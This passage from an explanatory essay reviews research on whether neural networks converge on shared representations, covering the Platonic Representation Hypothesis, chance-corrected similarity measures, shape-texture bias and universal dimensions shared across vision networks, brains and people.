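A and B agree perfectly about which pictures form pairs, but A puts bottles nearer to dogs and B puts them nearer to cars. The networks would appear to have converged if we looked only at the first row, but their agreement in the last row is little better than chance.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different tasks, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and networks learn from them about the reality that produced them.

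Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve more kinds of task agreed more with each other. They then gave language models the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images and gave vision networks the images themselves. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the nearest neighbours it gave each caption overlapped with those the vision networks gave the matching image. But the overlap reached only 0.16, which means that the networks shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average, though chance would give only about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap from full overlap is noise or a real difference.

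Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. The first is *task generality*. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer options. The second is *capacity*, since a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best solution, whatever its design. The third is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to fit their data in simple ways, which Huh and colleagues expect to grow stronger with size.

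Simplicity bias is a property of the learner, since minds that all favoured a different kind of simplicity might converge on a different representation. The hypothesis therefore combines an environment-structure account with the convergent reading of the mind-structure account.

Huh and colleagues also described an idealised world in which convergence is certain. Each event produces exactly one observation of each kind, such as one image and one sentence, and different events never produce the same observation. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together in time and observations picked at random. With enough data, the similarity such a network gives to observations a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

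log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If bottles and glasses each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and both appear in 0.5 per cent, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. In base 2, their similarity is about 5.6. A network that sees images and a network that reads sentences would calculate the same value, because both record the same events.

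The one-to-one assumption does not hold for real senses. Touch conveys the shape of a bottle but not its colour, and a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues accept that such differences limit convergence, and found that longer captions made language and vision networks more similar. The training task also mattered. CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions, resembled language models more than other vision networks did, but less so after further training to sort pictures into categories.

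### Correcting for chance

Large networks can score highly on similarity measures even if they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One reason is that a wide network describes each picture with a long list of numbers, which leaves more room for accidental matches. If two networks each spread n pictures evenly over d dimensions, their CKA by chance averages about d/(n − 1). With 1,024 pictures, that is 0.01 for 10 dimensions and 0.29 for 300. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap, with k neighbours per picture, is k/(n − 1), however wide the networks are.

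Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings so that images no longer went with their own captions, and then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles gave them a threshold τ that chance alone would exceed no more than about 5 per cent of the time. They then converted each real score s into

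(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and counted any score below the threshold as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

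The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the threshold depends mainly on whichever layers are most prone to accidental matches, even if the best real match is elsewhere. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large model seems to agree less. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction after correction. It is therefore still an open question whether the overall arrangement also converges.

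### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Comparing each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 is a loose test, because ten pictures are about 1 per cent of the set. If the set has few cars, two networks may both match a picture of a car to the same truck because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures, and the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

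A larger collection makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest pictures are much closer to the original. But on the stricter test, pairs of networks with the same kind of input still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, far higher than pairs that combined vision and language. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of pictures, whatever the size of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but make finer distinctions differently. Given a picture of a car, for example, a vision network may find another car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same model of car.

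Missing information explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agreement between vision and language networks stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Even then, it was only 51 to 58 per cent as high as agreement between vision networks on a measure that ranks all the distances between images, and 83 to 92 per cent as high on CKA, which gives most weight to the broadest differences. This is good evidence that the kind of input a mind receives affects how it groups things, even when the inputs describe the same scenes in detail.

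Koepke and colleagues also tested whether agreement keeps rising as language models improve. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models fell below the trend that Huh and colleagues had found, but the trend partly continued with measures closer to predicting text.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the scale of a comparison from the kind of information it uses. To study large-scale structure without comparing distances, they joined all the pictures into a single network of links with the smallest possible total length, called a *minimum spanning tree*, and counted the links that two trees shared. This overlap also rose with the ability of the models, and across the 204 pairs it correlated at 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap.

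However, a spanning tree always links each picture to its nearest neighbour. In the example with six pictures, the trees for A and B share three of their five links, and all three join a picture to its nearest neighbour in both networks. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links in the real networks they studied. The spanning trees therefore add only a little evidence that the overall arrangement converges.

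You et al. also gave shared links less weight if their lengths differed between the two networks. At the mildest setting, a link whose length differed by 10 per cent kept 91 per cent of its weight, and the average score kept more than four-fifths of its value. At a setting one hundred times as strict, such a link kept almost none of its weight, and the average score kept less than 6 per cent of its value. So the networks are broadly similar in which pictures are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

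Differences in training can produce exactly this pattern. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified world, two networks with different training tasks can agree perfectly on the order of all distances while disagreeing about their sizes. If one network gives two pictures a squared distance of D, the other gives them

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting of the training task. With t = 1/2, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The second pair of pictures is still further apart, but by much less. Real networks don't meet all the assumptions of the proof, and experiments on some of them contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

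### Shape, texture and the training pictures

Work on shape and texture shows how hard it can be to tell why a network groups pictures as it does. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". These networks build their answers from small patches of an image, so their design seemed likely to explain why they relied on texture.

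But the same design could learn to favour shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of different artworks, so that texture no longer revealed what an object was. The network then relied much more on outlines. Researchers have since used this network, for example in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, to check whether a preference for texture explains other differences between networks and people.

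In 2020 Katherine Hermann and colleagues found that less drastic changes to the training pictures also had an effect. Blurring them or distorting their colours made networks rely more on shape, while random cropping made them rely more on texture. A random crop may show only the left half of a bottle, so a network that has to answer "bottle" can't rely on the whole outline. By 2021 networks trained on much larger collections had closed part of the gap with people. The preference for texture, which once seemed to come from the networks' design, therefore depended heavily on their training.

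### Changing one factor at a time

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) used controlled comparisons of 224 models to test how design, training task and training images affect a network's similarity to the human brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this and similar studies as showing that training data and task often matter more than design.

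Design affects how quickly networks come to resemble brains. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, a 2024 study, found that before any training, convolutional networks resembled brain activity more closely than other designs did. A small vision transformer needed much more training to reach the same level of similarity.

Mahner and colleagues asked which features recur across 162 vision networks. They showed each network 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and used 50 *dimensions* to summarise which photographs it treated as similar. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight. For example, one might give high weights to animals and another to red things. A dimension's *universality* is close to 1 if it reappears in nearly every other network and close to 0 if it matches other networks no better than chance.

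They then compared networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Networks | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 64 | No statistically significant effect |
| Training task | 23 | Highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for tasks about flat image features |
| Size of the image collection | 12 | No detectable effect |
| Content of the image collection | 4 | 0.056 for faces alone, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

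Mahner and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single factor explains universality, but several factors could still matter. The comparison of designs was compatible with design explaining anywhere from none to 29 per cent of the variation. The 23 networks trained on different tasks had learned from a narrow range of images, and every group of them had an average score well below the typical 0.22. Together with the result for faces, this suggests that the variety of the training images matters more than their number.

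*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) seems to contradict the finding about design. It reports that a network's architectural family best predicts which other networks it resembles. Transformers formed one close group and convolutional networks another. Both results could be correct, since two families could have equally universal dimensions on average even if each has some dimensions that are shared mainly within the family. The study also used CKA and another measure that network size can inflate, and several of its transformers had learned from text as well as images. As with the clock and the pizza, whether two designs learn the same thing depends on what researchers compare.

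### Comparing networks with people

Mahner and colleagues also compared the networks with people. In an earlier experiment, people had seen three pictures of objects at a time and chosen the odd one out. The researchers split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half, and used each half to predict people's choices.

The more universal halves predicted 42 per cent of the choices correctly and the less universal halves predicted 37 per cent, a statistically reliable difference. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted people's choices better overall, with a correlation of 0.76.

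Other volunteers looked at the pictures with the highest weights on each dimension and judged what they had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions reflected a kind of object or another shared concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance. However, the less universal dimensions contributed just as much to the overall similarity between pictures in each network. They may include groupings that a network uses but people don't recognise.

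The results for brains are similar. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that each network still resembled human brain activity almost as much when reduced to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions. They argue that networks and brains are alike mainly because both learn these dimensions, rather than because they share a design or task.

These comparisons show which pictures networks treat as alike, but not which parts of a picture they treat as one object, which researchers studying object binding tried to find out. Most of the photographs that Mahner and colleagues used show a whole object in the centre. Two networks could treat exactly the same pictures of bottles as alike even if only one of them could represent a bottle as separate from the table.

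### One world or one source of data?

Networks might agree because people chose the data they all learned from, as the critic who raised the coarse-graining objection about the gas also argues. Most of that data concerns things of a size and kind that matter to people. Distinguishing bottles from dogs will therefore be useful for any network trained on it, even if another kind of observer would have no use for the distinction. Huh and colleagues add that networks are also alike because researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and because they favour designs that run well on existing computer chips.

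Two networks could also agree because both learn to exaggerate the same features. *Representation Biases* describes how networks can represent some features much more strongly than others that matter equally for their task, depending on how complex or common the features are. These biases appear in several designs and persist under different training methods. Design alone can't explain the agreement, since Mahner and colleagues found almost none when they tested untrained networks.

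A defender of convergence can reply that we shouldn't expect it from narrow data. As collections grow to include satellite images, medical scans and much else, the peculiarities of each source should matter less and networks should agree more. The low universality of the network trained only on faces fits this reply. But collections that grow by drawing on the same internet also come to share more material, which would increase agreement for a different reason. Both explanations predict Mahner and colleagues' finding that seven networks with the same design and task, but trained on different large collections of web images, had unusually similar universality scores.

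In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel and Szafraniec compare networks of one general design that learned from ordinary photographs or from satellite or biological images, which people don't usually see. Network size, amount of training and type of image all affected how closely the networks resembled human brains. The largest networks with the most training on ordinary photographs were the most similar. This suggests that brains and networks resemble each other partly because they receive similar images. The study doesn't settle whether the different networks would become more alike if they all learned from a wide enough range of sources.

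*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, that networks converge on the statistics of whatever produces their observations, from a stronger version, that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Accepting the stronger version requires some further reason to think that the shared patterns represent the world and aren't accidental. If people's choices help determine what the networks observe, agreement between them supports only the modest version.

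### Separating the world from the data

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary how they collect data while keeping the world fixed. They could do this in a simulated world, where they could record everything. One set of networks could learn from cameras that follow what interests people, another from cameras that move at random, and others from simulated touch or sonar. If the networks still formed the same groups, people's choices about what to photograph could not be the reason.

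The researchers would also need to vary the learners. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does part of this by comparing 35 vision networks that differ in design and training task but share the same training data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict what happens in a shared environment, and finds some evidence that they converge, within limits that depend on their design. To interpret such results, researchers would have to correct the similarity scores for chance, choose in advance which layers to compare, and measure how similar two copies of the same network are after separate training.

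The researchers would also need a second world with different regularities. Bottles could be rigid in the first world, while in the second the left and right halves of every bottle could move independently, although the bottles looked the same when still. If networks of every design, whichever sensors they used, treated the halves as one object in the first world and as two in the second, the world would explain the grouping. If only some designs made the change, the researchers would have found a part of the learner that matters. If the result depended on where the cameras pointed, the explanation would lie in how the networks came to see the bottles.
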